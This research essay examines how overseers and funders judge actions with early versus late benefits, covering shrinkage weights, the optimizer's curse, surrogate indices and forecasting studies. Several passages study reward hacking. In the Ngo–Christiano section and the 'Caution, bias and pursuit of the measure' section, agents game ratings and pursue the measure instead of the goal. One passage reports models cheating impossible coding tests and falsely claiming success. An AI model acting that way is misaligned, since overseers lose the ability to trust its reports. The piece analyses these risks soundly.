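Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* estimates how quickly forecast error grows in practice by comparing predicted with actual results in randomised trials from development economics, over horizons of 1 to 20 years. After a correction for bias, the noise grew fairly gradually and roughly in a straight line, though a curve was also consistent with the data. Turning this into weights required assuming that long-run effects average zero and vary no more widely than short-run ones. The weights depend heavily on both assumptions.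 Basic research, for example, might mostly produce nothing and occasionally an enormous benefit, in which case late effects would vary more. In the example, the cancer programme wins once the variance of late effects exceeds about 2.7, even if their average is 0.

### Why a lopsided portfolio proves little

A funder who weights forecasts correctly can still end up supporting mostly measurable projects. Suppose the funder picks the project with the highest weighted forecast from ten early and ten late ones, all drawn from the distributions above with both averages at 0, so that the two kinds are equally good on average. The weighted forecasts for early projects are twice as spread out as those for late ones, so an early project has the highest forecast nearly nine times in ten. Someone who looked only at what the funder supported could easily conclude, wrongly, that the funder was biased towards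 measurable projects.

Looking back at famous successes is also misleading. Among projects whose true effect turned out to be 2, an ideal overseer would have given the early ones an average score of 1.6 and the late ones 0.4. A historian who traced great medical advances back to their first funding applications would find that overseers had underrated nearly all of the basic research. A historian of late projects that ended badly would find that overseers had overrated them, but few people write such histories.

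This is why the test groups projects by the score they received rather than by outcome. If the overseer's forecasts are right, early and late projects that both scored 0.4 will both average 0.4. With n projects of each kind, and outcomes that someone can eventually measure exactly, the standard error of the gap between the two averages is 1/√n. A bias of 0.8 would then be twice its standard error with about seven projects of each kind, and a bias of 0.2 with a hundred. Real research programmes are influenced by the same fashions and discoveries, so their outcomes are not independent and the test would need more of them, all old enough to have finished.

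### When the overseer's starting point is wrong

Suppose that late benefits really average 1 instead of 0. The best forecast for the cancer programme is then 1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2, which is higher than the campaign's 0.8. An overseer who still believes that the average is 0 forecasts 0.4 for the programme and wrongly chooses the campaign. The programme is the better choice whenever the true average is above 0.5.

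This overseer has a real measurability bias. It scores every late project 0.8 too low, whatever the raw estimate, and the test would detect this. When one early and one late project are drawn at random, the late one should be chosen 84% of the time, but this overseer chooses it only 58% of the time. The average value of the chosen project falls from 1.08 to 0.97.

An error in the prior mean passes into the forecast multiplied by 1 − w, which is 0.8 for late benefits and 0.2 for early ones. A funder whose prior means were equally wrong for both would therefore misjudge late projects by four times as much. Evidence that could correct the prior is also scarcer for late projects, because hundreds of screening campaigns have finished and reported their results, while few people have traced a finding about cells through to its effect on patients. This is a strong reason to think that judging by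 forecast favours goals that are easy to measure, since the forecaster's inexperience with late outcomes adds noise and also leaves the overseer dependent on a starting assumption that experience has hardly tested.

Even companies with plenty of data find this difficult. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) work on Meta's large online experiments, where past results can supply a prior. They still warn that forecasts of this type are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the same experiments are used to decide which options to keep. Their method adjusts the weight for each experiment to reduce the damage from a bad prior. A funder with few finished research programmes has much less data for such adjustments.

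A wrong prior could also favour projects whose benefits come late. If basic research on average did less good than the overseer assumed, the same arithmetic would push every score for it too high. The formula doesn't determine the direction of the error, but researchers have found that forecasts of long-run effects built from early measurements tend to be too low, which would hurt these projects.

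An overseer can get the weight wrong as well as the mean. If they think the errors in late estimates have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, they would give those estimates a weight of only about 0.06. Promising late projects would then score too low and unpromising ones too high, so the errors would cancel out across all late projects. But a funder cares mostly about promising projects, and among those the scores would favour the ones with early benefits.

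### The optimizer's curse

An overseer who applies no weights makes the opposite mistake. If the raw estimates are 1 for the campaign and 2 for the cancer programme, the overseer picks the cancer programme and expects an effect of 2. Late projects with that estimate have an average effect of only 0.4, so the funder gets far less than expected and, on average, gives up 0.4 by not choosing the campaign.

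*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this disappointment its name. It showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased before the choice, because the highest estimate is likelier than the others to contain an error in its favour. In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty such options it would average about 2. The same effect raised the average top score of the ten equally good projects from 0.5 to 0.65.

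The curse shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gap is one standard deviation of the error, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, up from the original 0.22. When the gap is two standard deviations, the average disappointment falls to 0.21.

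If all the estimates are equally noisy, choosing the highest is still the right decision, and only the expectation is inflated, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). But the estimates for the campaign and the cancer programme are not equally noisy, so the curse changes which project is chosen. An overseer who picks the highest raw estimate from ten early and ten late projects will choose a late one nearly nine times in ten. With correct weights, the overseer would choose an early one equally often. The highest of the ten late estimates averages about 3.4, but the project behind it is worth about 0.7. The highest of the ten early estimates averages 1.7, and that project is worth about 1.4. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a review of bias and noise in decision-making, describes the same reversal among applicants. A fixed bar for raw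 scores admits too many people from the group with noisier scores, and an evaluator who weights the scores correctly does the opposite.

A closely related curse affects auctions with real money. The review mentions a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. An overseer who trains an agent repeats this kind of selection many times. If the overseer rewards raw estimates, the agent learns that the easiest way to score highly is to promise large results in the distant future, because the errors are largest there.

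Smith and Winkler's remedy is the weighting formula, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". How best to apply it depends partly on the purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that different aims, such as picking the best option and accurately estimating how much the chosen option will deliver, call for different corrections. For training, the ranking matters most, though the funder's accountants would care more about the accuracy of the estimate.

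Measures against one error can easily cause the other. An overseer worried about inflated promises might give long-run estimates no weight, which would make the agent indifferent to anything that takes decades, while one worried about neglecting basic research might give them full weight. The correct weight is somewhere in between, and it applies to harms as well as benefits. A raw estimate of −2 for a late harm becomes −0.4 after weighting, so an overseer with noisy forecasts should expect to let through some actions that do lasting damage.

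### Ngo and Christiano on long feedback loops

So far the example has treated the forecaster as a formula. A trained AI system is less transparent, and training it on tasks with quick feedback may not teach it what its developers intended. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, debated this with Christiano in an online exchange about *What failure looks like*, the essay in which Christiano contrasted persuading Bob with helping him.

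Ngo agreed that trial and error on real tasks with long feedback loops is very hard. He expected developers to avoid it by training systems to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops, then using them on tasks with long ones. He saw little reason for a system trained this way, with a detailed understanding of the world, to favour measurable goals. Similarly, he argued, people given verbal instructions in an unfamiliar field can quickly learn its more sophisticated concepts and work towards those, not only towards measurable goals.

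Christiano called this the key point and admitted that his essay had passed over it. He thought that many kinds of system could go from planning over 100 days to planning over 10,000. But he objected that learning to handle longer horizons does not imply learning to move from "the measurable to the unmeasurable". A system could still pursue a longer-term version of whatever its training had measured. For example, an agent trained to reduce reported crime over a month might become very good at reducing reported crime over a decade.

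Ngo replied that the goal would be less definite than this picture implies. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years, so training on the short task would not determine what the agent should want on the long one. He thought a general habit of following instructions was much more likely to carry over, and such a habit does not strongly favour measurable goals. Christiano answered that "follow instructions" is close to another goal, which is to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Both fit the training data, and the second might fit it better because it also explains cases where people rated bad work highly.

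They then turned to whether anyone would notice. Ngo distinguished feedback that is easy enough to collect for training from the more laborious checks that people can make once an AI system is in use. Whole academic disciplines might study the effects of an important system for years, and a system that never trained on those checks would have had no practice at gaming them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two, because developers would look for training methods that do well on the later checks. He thought that 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans were a realistic amount of data. If training already covers timescales from one second to one month, a span of six orders of magnitude, then extending it to two years adds only about one more. He regarded the later checks and the training feedback as basically the same kind of thing, and what people really want as something different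 from both.

Ngo also argued that choosing between systems by their results over years has a weak effect, because it is slow and most of what developers achieve comes from deliberate design and quick experiments. He further argued that early in training a system may have no concept of reward and little ability to fool anyone, but it always has the instructions in front of it. Its motives might therefore form around what people ask for before it could learn to exploit their ratings.

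By the end, Ngo found the argument more plausible, mainly because he now took it to be about seeking high ratings in general rather than narrow goals such as reducing reported crime. Neither he nor Christiano could establish which way of generalising is more natural. Christiano called this an open empirical question and thought developers would most likely find techniques that work, but his essay was about what happens if they don't.

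The exchange is about what agents want, but the same difficulty applies to forecasters. A forecaster trained on resolved questions learns to predict what the person resolving them will record. The recorded number of people screened will be close to the true number. But if the question is whether a programme improved cancer treatment, the forecaster might learn to predict whether a review committee would say it did. Its forecasts could be perfectly calibrated about the committee and still mislead the funder. No choice of weights would correct this, because the forecasts would be about the committee's judgement rather than the treatment itself.

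A recent experiment gives some idea of how far skills carry over. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Training on maths problems, with a program checking the answers, raised the model's score on a maths test from 71.6% to 79.8% and its win rate in a standard comparison of open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on open-ended prompts, with a reward model that had learned human preferences, raised the maths score almost as much, to 79.2%, and the win rate much more, to 61.2%. A model from earlier work, trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, reached a win rate of only 30.3%.

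Ngo could point to the large gain from maths alone, and Christiano to the gap that remained, but the result fully supports neither. An AI judge decided which replies were better, so "open-ended" quality here was still something developers measured immediately. The experiment also shows only the models' abilities, not their goals. The comparison is discouraging for long-run forecasts in one respect, because closing the gap took feedback on the open-ended task itself, and nobody can collect such feedback for the next forty years of cancer research.

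### Would people notice?

Another critic of Christiano's essay, writing at the end of the 2010s, doubted that people would keep optimising the wrong thing. The critic argued that people generally try a new tool on everything and stop where it doesn't work. For example, in the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented a fast method for finding the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to common sense.

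The critic also saw no sign of the predicted trend in the AI systems of the time, and asked why difficulty with hard-to-measure goals should matter more than machine learning's other weaknesses, such as its need for large datasets or its trouble with cause and effect. One respondent expected machine learning to overcome all of these weaknesses in time, but thought that the effort to get systems to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the most likely to fail. The same respondent added that Christiano's scenario assumes AI systems that run most of the economy. Another pointed out that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could ignore.

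Dantzig could see that the diet was absurd before he tried it. A mistake in the cancer programme would be harder to notice. A slight bias towards screening campaigns produces a list of sensible projects, each with good results after a year. The loss is in treatments that nobody developed, which don't appear in hospital records.

The measurable option can also be the right choice even when it is visibly flawed. Clarke gives the example of American police departments using predictive algorithms that are biased against people of colour. A chief who stopped using them might see reported crime rise and lose the job. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah responded that it wasn't obvious whether keeping the algorithms was worse than dropping them, since the realistic alternative might be more crime, higher costs and the biases of human officers. Clarke accepted this but added that each decision to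 keep the algorithms can make them harder to remove later, a harm that is itself difficult to quantify. Choosing the algorithm would show a measurability bias if the overseer ignored that harm, but not if they had estimated it carefully.

Competition could also favour measurable goals, even if every overseer judged fairly. Christiano replied to Ngo that organisations with measurable goals find them easier to pursue and so tend to gain resources from the rest. Ngo objected that a firm that chases revenue this year may go bankrupt sooner than one that looks further ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a related gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The gap widens in the model, which would make automated work spread fastest where verification is cheap, even if nobody had misjudged the value of other work.

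### Caution, bias and pursuit of the measure

A funder who sees an agent propose one screening campaign after another could be looking at any of the following.

| What is happening | What would reveal it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer rightly prefers predictable benefits | Early and late projects with equal scores do equally well | Better evidence about late benefits |
| The overseer's forecast is biased | Late projects do better than early ones with equal scores | A better prior, or better weights |
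| The agent pursues the measure itself | The agent raises the measure when doing so does no good | Changes to how the agent is trained |

Justified caution should fade as evidence arrives. Gabaix and Laibson's patient decision-makers often reverse their choices as a benefit draws closer, because they see it more clearly. Unlike people who struggle with self-control, they don't want to commit themselves in advance. If a pilot year strongly supports the cancer programme and the overseer's ranking doesn't change at all, the ranking probably reflects something other than caution.

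An agent may also pursue the measure instead of the goal. This is a separate problem, because it can arise even if the measure has been accurate for every action the overseer has seen. Suppose hospital records are an excellent guide to the benefits of screening. An agent that aims only to improve the records might find a way to have more harmless growths recorded as cancers caught early. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, warns that a reward which a program can verify may still be easy to game. For example, automatic checks on how well an agent searches for information are easy to run and repeat, but agents exploit them because they can pass without searching well.

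Recent models have produced the appearance of success when the real goal was out of reach. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of their own models on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results don't establish whether the models were pursuing the reward itself or had just learned bad habits.

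If an overseer judges by forecast, correcting its prior on late benefits would stop training from favouring the wrong projects. But an agent that wants high scores would respond by studying the corrected overseer. If the overseer began to value basic research properly, the agent would write more persuasive proposals for basic research.

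## How well can long-run effects be predicted from early evidence?

How much weight to give an estimate of long-run effects depends on how large the errors in such estimates are and whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. Researchers can measure this by taking trials whose later results are already known, predicting those results from the early data alone, and comparing the two. They have also compared people's forecasts with what eventually happened. These tests cover periods from two months to 25 years, all shorter than the forty years of the cancer programme.

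### The surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a drug shrinks tumours instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into a single prediction. The method needs data from an experiment in which some people received a treatment and others did not, with only early results so far. It also needs older records that contain both the early measurements and the eventual outcome, but these need not show who received the treatment.

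1. From the older records, learn h(s) = E[Y | S = s], the average outcome Y among people whose early measurements S were s. This function is the surrogate index.
2. Apply h to everyone in the experiment, which gives each person a predicted outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the untreated group from the average prediction in the treated group.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points, and in the older records each extra point went with $100 more in yearly earnings. The estimated long-run effect is then $400 a year. With several surrogates and a linear h, the estimate is the sum of their contributions. The older records determine how much each early result counts, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether maths matters more than reading.

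Under three assumptions, this estimate equals the true long-run effect on average. Unconfoundedness means that the treated and untreated groups did not differ beforehand in any relevant way that the researchers can't adjust for. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy means that the early measurements capture everything the treatment does to the long-run outcome, so also knowing whether a person was treated would not improve the prediction. Comparability means that the same early measurements lead to the same average outcome in the experiment as in the older records.

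A funder could try this for basic research by assigning grants at random among similar laboratories and comparing their early findings. To learn h, the funder would need records from 1980s laboratories that include the same early measurements and the treatments that eventually followed. Comparability would fail if a promising result in cells now leads to a treatment more often than it did then. Surrogacy would fail if grants also do good in ways that nobody records, such as by training a student who makes a discovery elsewhere ten years later.

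Researchers cannot detect such failures from the early data. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions cannot be tested when no single dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. If surrogacy may fail and the outcome can be any number, the data are consistent with any value of the true effect. Researchers therefore have to bound the error by judging how much the treatment could change the outcome among people with the same early measurements. If that change is at most c, the estimate is off by at most c.

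### What an early measurement can miss

Suppose a programme raises two traits by 0.2 each, and researchers measure only one of them. Each unit of either trait adds 0.5 to the outcome, so the true effect is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the traits were uncorrelated in past data, h has a slope of 0.5 on the measured trait, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, half the true effect.

If people who had more of one trait also tended to have more of the other, the slope of h on the measured trait includes part of the other trait's effect. With equally variable traits and a correlation of 0.5, the slope rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the estimate to 0.15. The higher estimate is closer to the truth for a programme that raises both traits, but too high for one that raises only the measured trait, as a school might do by teaching to the test.

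| Effect on measured trait | Effect on unmeasured trait | True long-run effect | Estimate if traits were uncorrelated | Estimate if correlation was 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| +0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the bottom row the programme does harm, yet both estimates are positive. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change to an online service that increases engagement at first but later drives users away. It also warns that surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogates. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily now and are still using it next year, so past data exaggerate the effect of extra use this month on whether people stay.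 Estimates that ignore such hidden causes are too high. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for this situation.

Adding surrogates usually improves predictions. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who judges adverts by clicks, because clicks on informative adverts used to predict purchases. A clickbait advert would then score well without making anyone more interested in the product. If the advertiser also measures how long people stay on the website, the clickbait scores lower. But the advertiser has to know what to measure, and in the cancer programme that may depend on biology nobody has worked out yet.

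### Tests against known outcomes

The errors can go either way in theory, so only past cases can show which way they tend to go. Athey and colleagues used data from a randomised trial of a job-assistance programme in California, which followed welfare recipients for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for 5,445 people in Riverside and learned h from 13,725 people in three other places. The programme raised Riverside's average quarterly employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The index's estimate from the first six quarters of data was 6.1 points.

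Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gives an estimate of 11.7, which is too high because the early gains faded. The index instead used records from the other places to estimate how much early employment tends to persist. With only one quarter of data, however, its estimate was 1.1. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine years being averaged.

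The economist David Bernard, with Jojo Lee and Victor Wang, ran the same kind of test on nine long-running development economics trials of treatments including cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy. On average, the index underestimated the long-run benefits by 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome, whichever method they used to learn h. They attribute this to missing surrogates and to bias in the models that predict the outcomes. The underestimate did not depend on how accurately h predicted outcomes in the older data, so a funder could not treat a good fit there as evidence that the index was reliable.

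The index's greater precision partly made up for this. Its standard errors were on average 52% as large as those from the actual long-run results, because it leaves out variation in people's lives that is unrelated to the surrogates. Suppose a trial that waited for the real outcome would have a standard error of 0.1, and so a mean squared error of 0.01. The index's mean squared error would be about 0.005 (0.05² from bias plus 0.052² from noise), so the early prediction would be more accurate than the late measurement. In a larger trial with a standard error of 0.04, the mean squared error would be about 0.0016 for waiting and 0.0029 for the index, so waiting would be more accurate.

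This calculation treats the bias as constant. Using eight of the trials, Rethink Priorities put the average underestimate at 0.047, with a standard error of 0.027, so the true average could be close to zero. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.133, nearly three times the average, although noise in both estimates may explain part of this spread. Trials with long follow-ups are also unusual, since researchers probably keep following the programmes that looked promising early on. This could make long-run effects seem more predictable than they are.

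If the underestimate is real, an overseer who measures early benefits and predicts late ones with an index will have a measurability bias of about that size. Adding 0.05 to every late estimate would remove the average error in development trials, but a funder of cell biology has no comparable set of finished trials to calculate a correction from.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* reports a test on school cash transfers in Colombia, in which the index predicted effects well over five years but poorly over ten, because fewer of the useful early variables were available for the ten-year prediction. Some of the difficulty of predicting over long horizons may therefore come from early data that nobody recorded, and future researchers could collect more of it.

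Online companies can test the method on many more cases, though over much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict the effects over 63 days of 1,098 changes to the company's personalisation algorithms. When each change was classed as significantly good, significantly bad or neither, the predicted and measured effects gave the same result about 95% of the time.

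That 95% is less impressive than it looks because about 79% of the measured effects were not significant, so always answering "neither" would have been right 79% of the time. The index found 65% of the changes that were significantly good at two months. The two-month results agreed with 79% of its launch recommendations, and none of the recommended changes proved significantly harmful. Here too, the first 14 days made up more than a fifth of the outcome.

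Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests are worth using even though they miss a third of the good changes. Netflix could make up the loss by running about 53% more experiments, and the shorter tests free up far more capacity than that. An AI agent in training could also benefit from trading accuracy for speed, because it needs many rounds of feedback. But a research funder can't easily start 50% more programmes to replace the ones that an early measurement wrongly rejected.

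### When the early result points the wrong way

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, could not find one experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The participants thought that published work overstates how often reversals happen because reversals make better stories.

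Effects more often change in size. A badge that Pinterest introduced raised daily users by 7% soon after launch, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, some effects of changing the amount of advertising more than doubled between two months and one year.

There is little public evidence on this, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge. Companies tend to stop experiments with very bad early results, so they seldom learn whether the results would have improved later. The existing tests can also be too weak to find a problem. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A targeting rule built on the index also did about as well as one built on the true outcome, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had little power to detect a difference.

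The reversals that do happen cluster in three areas: changes to how platforms judge the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and pricing experiments in which the time between booking and travel distorts the early results. The clearest case is from Facebook, which gave a random group of users a news feed with weaker quality filters. After a month these users were more active by most measures than users who had kept the filters, but after two years they were less active overall. The largest effects came from removing the filters against clickbait and pages built to show adverts.

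YouTube saw the opposite when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or like tabloids. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. These users put more effort into refining their searches, which could be mistaken for engagement, and then gradually came back less often.

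In medicine, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found that two heart drugs increased deaths despite promising early evidence. Patients who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The investigators took patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. The results, published in 1991, showed that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Most of the extra deaths were from abnormal heart rhythms.

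CAST shows that a surrogate can fail even when the result does not take decades to emerge. The count of irregular beats had predicted deaths accurately among untreated patients, but the drugs also affected the heart in a way the count did not capture. This is a real example of the hypothetical case in the bottom row of the earlier table.

Reversals also matter more in training than their rarity suggests. Platform staff try many kinds of changes, few of which resemble clickbait. An agent that searches many possible changes for the highest predicted activity would find clickbait quickly, because clickbait scores well after a month. A workshop participant described how people could cause the same problem. If engagement at seven days had predicted engagement at sixty in past experiments, a team could send every user a notification every seven days, which would raise the early number so that it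 no longer predicted the later one.

Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning surrogates from past experiments instead of ordinary records where possible. The researcher compares the early and late effects of many past changes and looks for early effects that predict late ones. This avoids mistaking the effect of users' free time for an effect of the product. But it requires at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates, and an index learned from changes to notifications may be very misleading about changes to ranking. Many platforms have too few long experiments, even those that run more than 10,000 experiments a year. The participants also found that complicated indices often did little better than the early value of the outcome itself, and that decision-makers lost trust in an index when nobody could explain why it had changed.

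### How accurate are people's forecasts?

An overseer can form a judgement by reading about the programme and thinking about how it works, rather than relying on a formula. Past long-range predictions provide surprisingly little evidence of how good such judgements are. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that records forecasts about its own grants, points out that earlier forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence, and that there is usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with.

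Most research on forecasting is also about the state of the world, such as who will win an election. But to judge an action, an overseer needs to know how the outcome would differ without it. Bernard drew this distinction in a funding proposal on the website Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. Randomised trials are a good source of questions about effects because the control group shows what would have happened without the treatment.

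For the resulting study, *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials that had measured effects at least five years after treatment. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than members of the public. Experienced forecasters also beat academics on the main measure of accuracy, which accounted for the whole range of outcomes people considered likely. But neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks.

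In a progress report on Manifund, Bernard explains that the experienced forecasters did better because they were less overconfident than the other groups, though every group was overconfident. When he scored only people's central estimates, the difference between the forecasters and the academics was no longer significant. Forecasting experience seems to have helped people judge how wrong they might be, but not what the effect would be. This is still useful to the funder, because an overconfident overseer will give late estimates too much weight.

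Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, details of the intervention or background on the place where it happened. They found no evidence that any of this improved accuracy. This is discouraging for an overseer whose assistants mainly supply background reading, but a few paragraphs of context are much weaker help than the long investigations amplification is supposed to make possible.

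Choosing between actions may be easier than predicting their exact effects. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments, on subjects from psychotherapy to vaccination. Given two policies and an outcome, 65% of individual experts correctly picked the policy with the larger effect, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging the forecasts of a crowd gave the correct answer more often.

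Forecasters tend to be too optimistic. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, though the average forecast for a project was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Mats Ahrenshop and colleagues found the same optimism in forecasts about a single field trial, even among people who had learned that a pilot found no effect. Those who considered themselves experts on the subject were especially reluctant to change their minds.

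The index underestimated effects in the development trials, while people overestimate them. An overseer who used an index to predict the screening campaign's benefits but asked biologists to predict the cancer programme's could therefore favour basic research merely because the methods differed. These studies can't establish whether human judgement has a measurability bias, because few of the forecasts concern outcomes decades away and none of the studies compares equally promising actions with early and late benefits.

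### How quickly does accuracy fall?

The longest test of human forecasts comes from political science. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that experts and other well-informed people made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the probability that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

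Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the scores implied by their regressions. The base-rate column shows the score of someone who knew in advance what fraction of the nuclear questions would come true and gave that fraction as the probability for each one.

| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons, experts | Nuclear weapons, others | Nuclear weapons, base rate | Borders, non-experts |
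|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The error grew by 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons, where experts kept an advantage over other forecasters. It grew by 0.005 a year on borders, where specialists were no better than anyone else. Knowledge of centrifuges and weapons programmes evidently helped forecasters predict the following decades in a way that knowledge of separatist movements did not.

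Brier scores can rise over longer horizons without forecasters losing skill, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, so there is more to get wrong. The base-rate score for nuclear weapons rose by about 0.004 a year between the 5-year and 25-year questions, twice as fast as the forecasters' error. Even non-experts, who did worse than the base rate at five years, did better than it at 25. On borders, the base rate would have scored about 0.17 at 25 years, only slightly worse than the forecasters.

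These results show that useful forecasts over 25 years are possible, at least on some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They answered quickly, on a scale that had nothing between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. The few countries that did change status therefore had a large influence on the scores. The experts' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred. The questions were also about the state of the world, which is easier to find out than the effect of an action.

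The best available figure for effects comes from the Rethink Priorities analysis mentioned earlier, which Bernard based on surrogate index predictions. Simply comparing short and long forecasts can mislead, because people may avoid making long forecasts about anything that looks hard. Bernard therefore compared predictions of the same result over different time horizons. For example, one can predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years from the first two years of data or the first six, which gives horizons of eight and four years.

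After correction for the average bias, the squared error grew by 0.0009 squared standard deviations of the outcome for each additional year (95% interval −0.0013 to 0.0031). Without the restriction to the same result, it grew by 0.0026 (95% interval −0.0006 to 0.0058). Both intervals include zero, so it's possible that the error doesn't grow at all over 20 years.

We can use the earlier weighting formula, w = v / (v + σ²), to work out what this would mean for a forty-year forecast. Bernard took v, the variance of true effects, to be 0.054, the variance of the long-run effects in the trials. If the squared error σ² starts at zero and grows linearly, the weights are as follows.

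| Growth in squared error per year | Weight on a forecast after 40 years | Years until the weight falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (inside both intervals) | 1 | Never |
| 0.0009 (same result compared) | 0.60 | 561 |
| 0.0026 (all forecasts compared) | 0.34 | 187 |
| 0.0058 (highest value in either interval) | 0.19 | 84 |

All of these weights are higher than the 0.09 that the illustrative figures for Gabaix and Laibson's model gave at forty years. If Bernard's central estimate applied to basic research, an overseer who ignored the cancer programme because its benefits are forty years away would be making a serious mistake. But this result depends on extending a straight line well past the data. The weight falls to 10% after 68 years if error grows at an increasing rate, and after 13,276 years if the growth in error slows.

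The trials also had an advantage that the cancer programme lacks, because they started from early measurements such as health, schooling and income, and researchers had data on how these relate to people's later lives. Even then, the predictions were imperfect from the first years. Bernard's model assumes that the error is zero when the horizon is zero, which is reasonable when the surrogates include the outcome itself, as income this year does for income next year. But nothing a laboratory measures in its pilot year is an early version of a cancer treatment, so the funder's error would start well above zero. The funder couldn't use the growth rate from development trials to estimate how far above.

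## Can AI forecasters be trained on outcomes that arrive late?

The people in these studies had little practice at long forecasts because feedback on them is rare. An AI system can practise on thousands of questions in a few days if somebody knows the answers. The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Whether similar training can work for outcomes that take decades depends on where the answers would come from.

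### How good are AI forecasters now?

ForecastBench is a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the rest from data series such as share prices or protest counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on the platform questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

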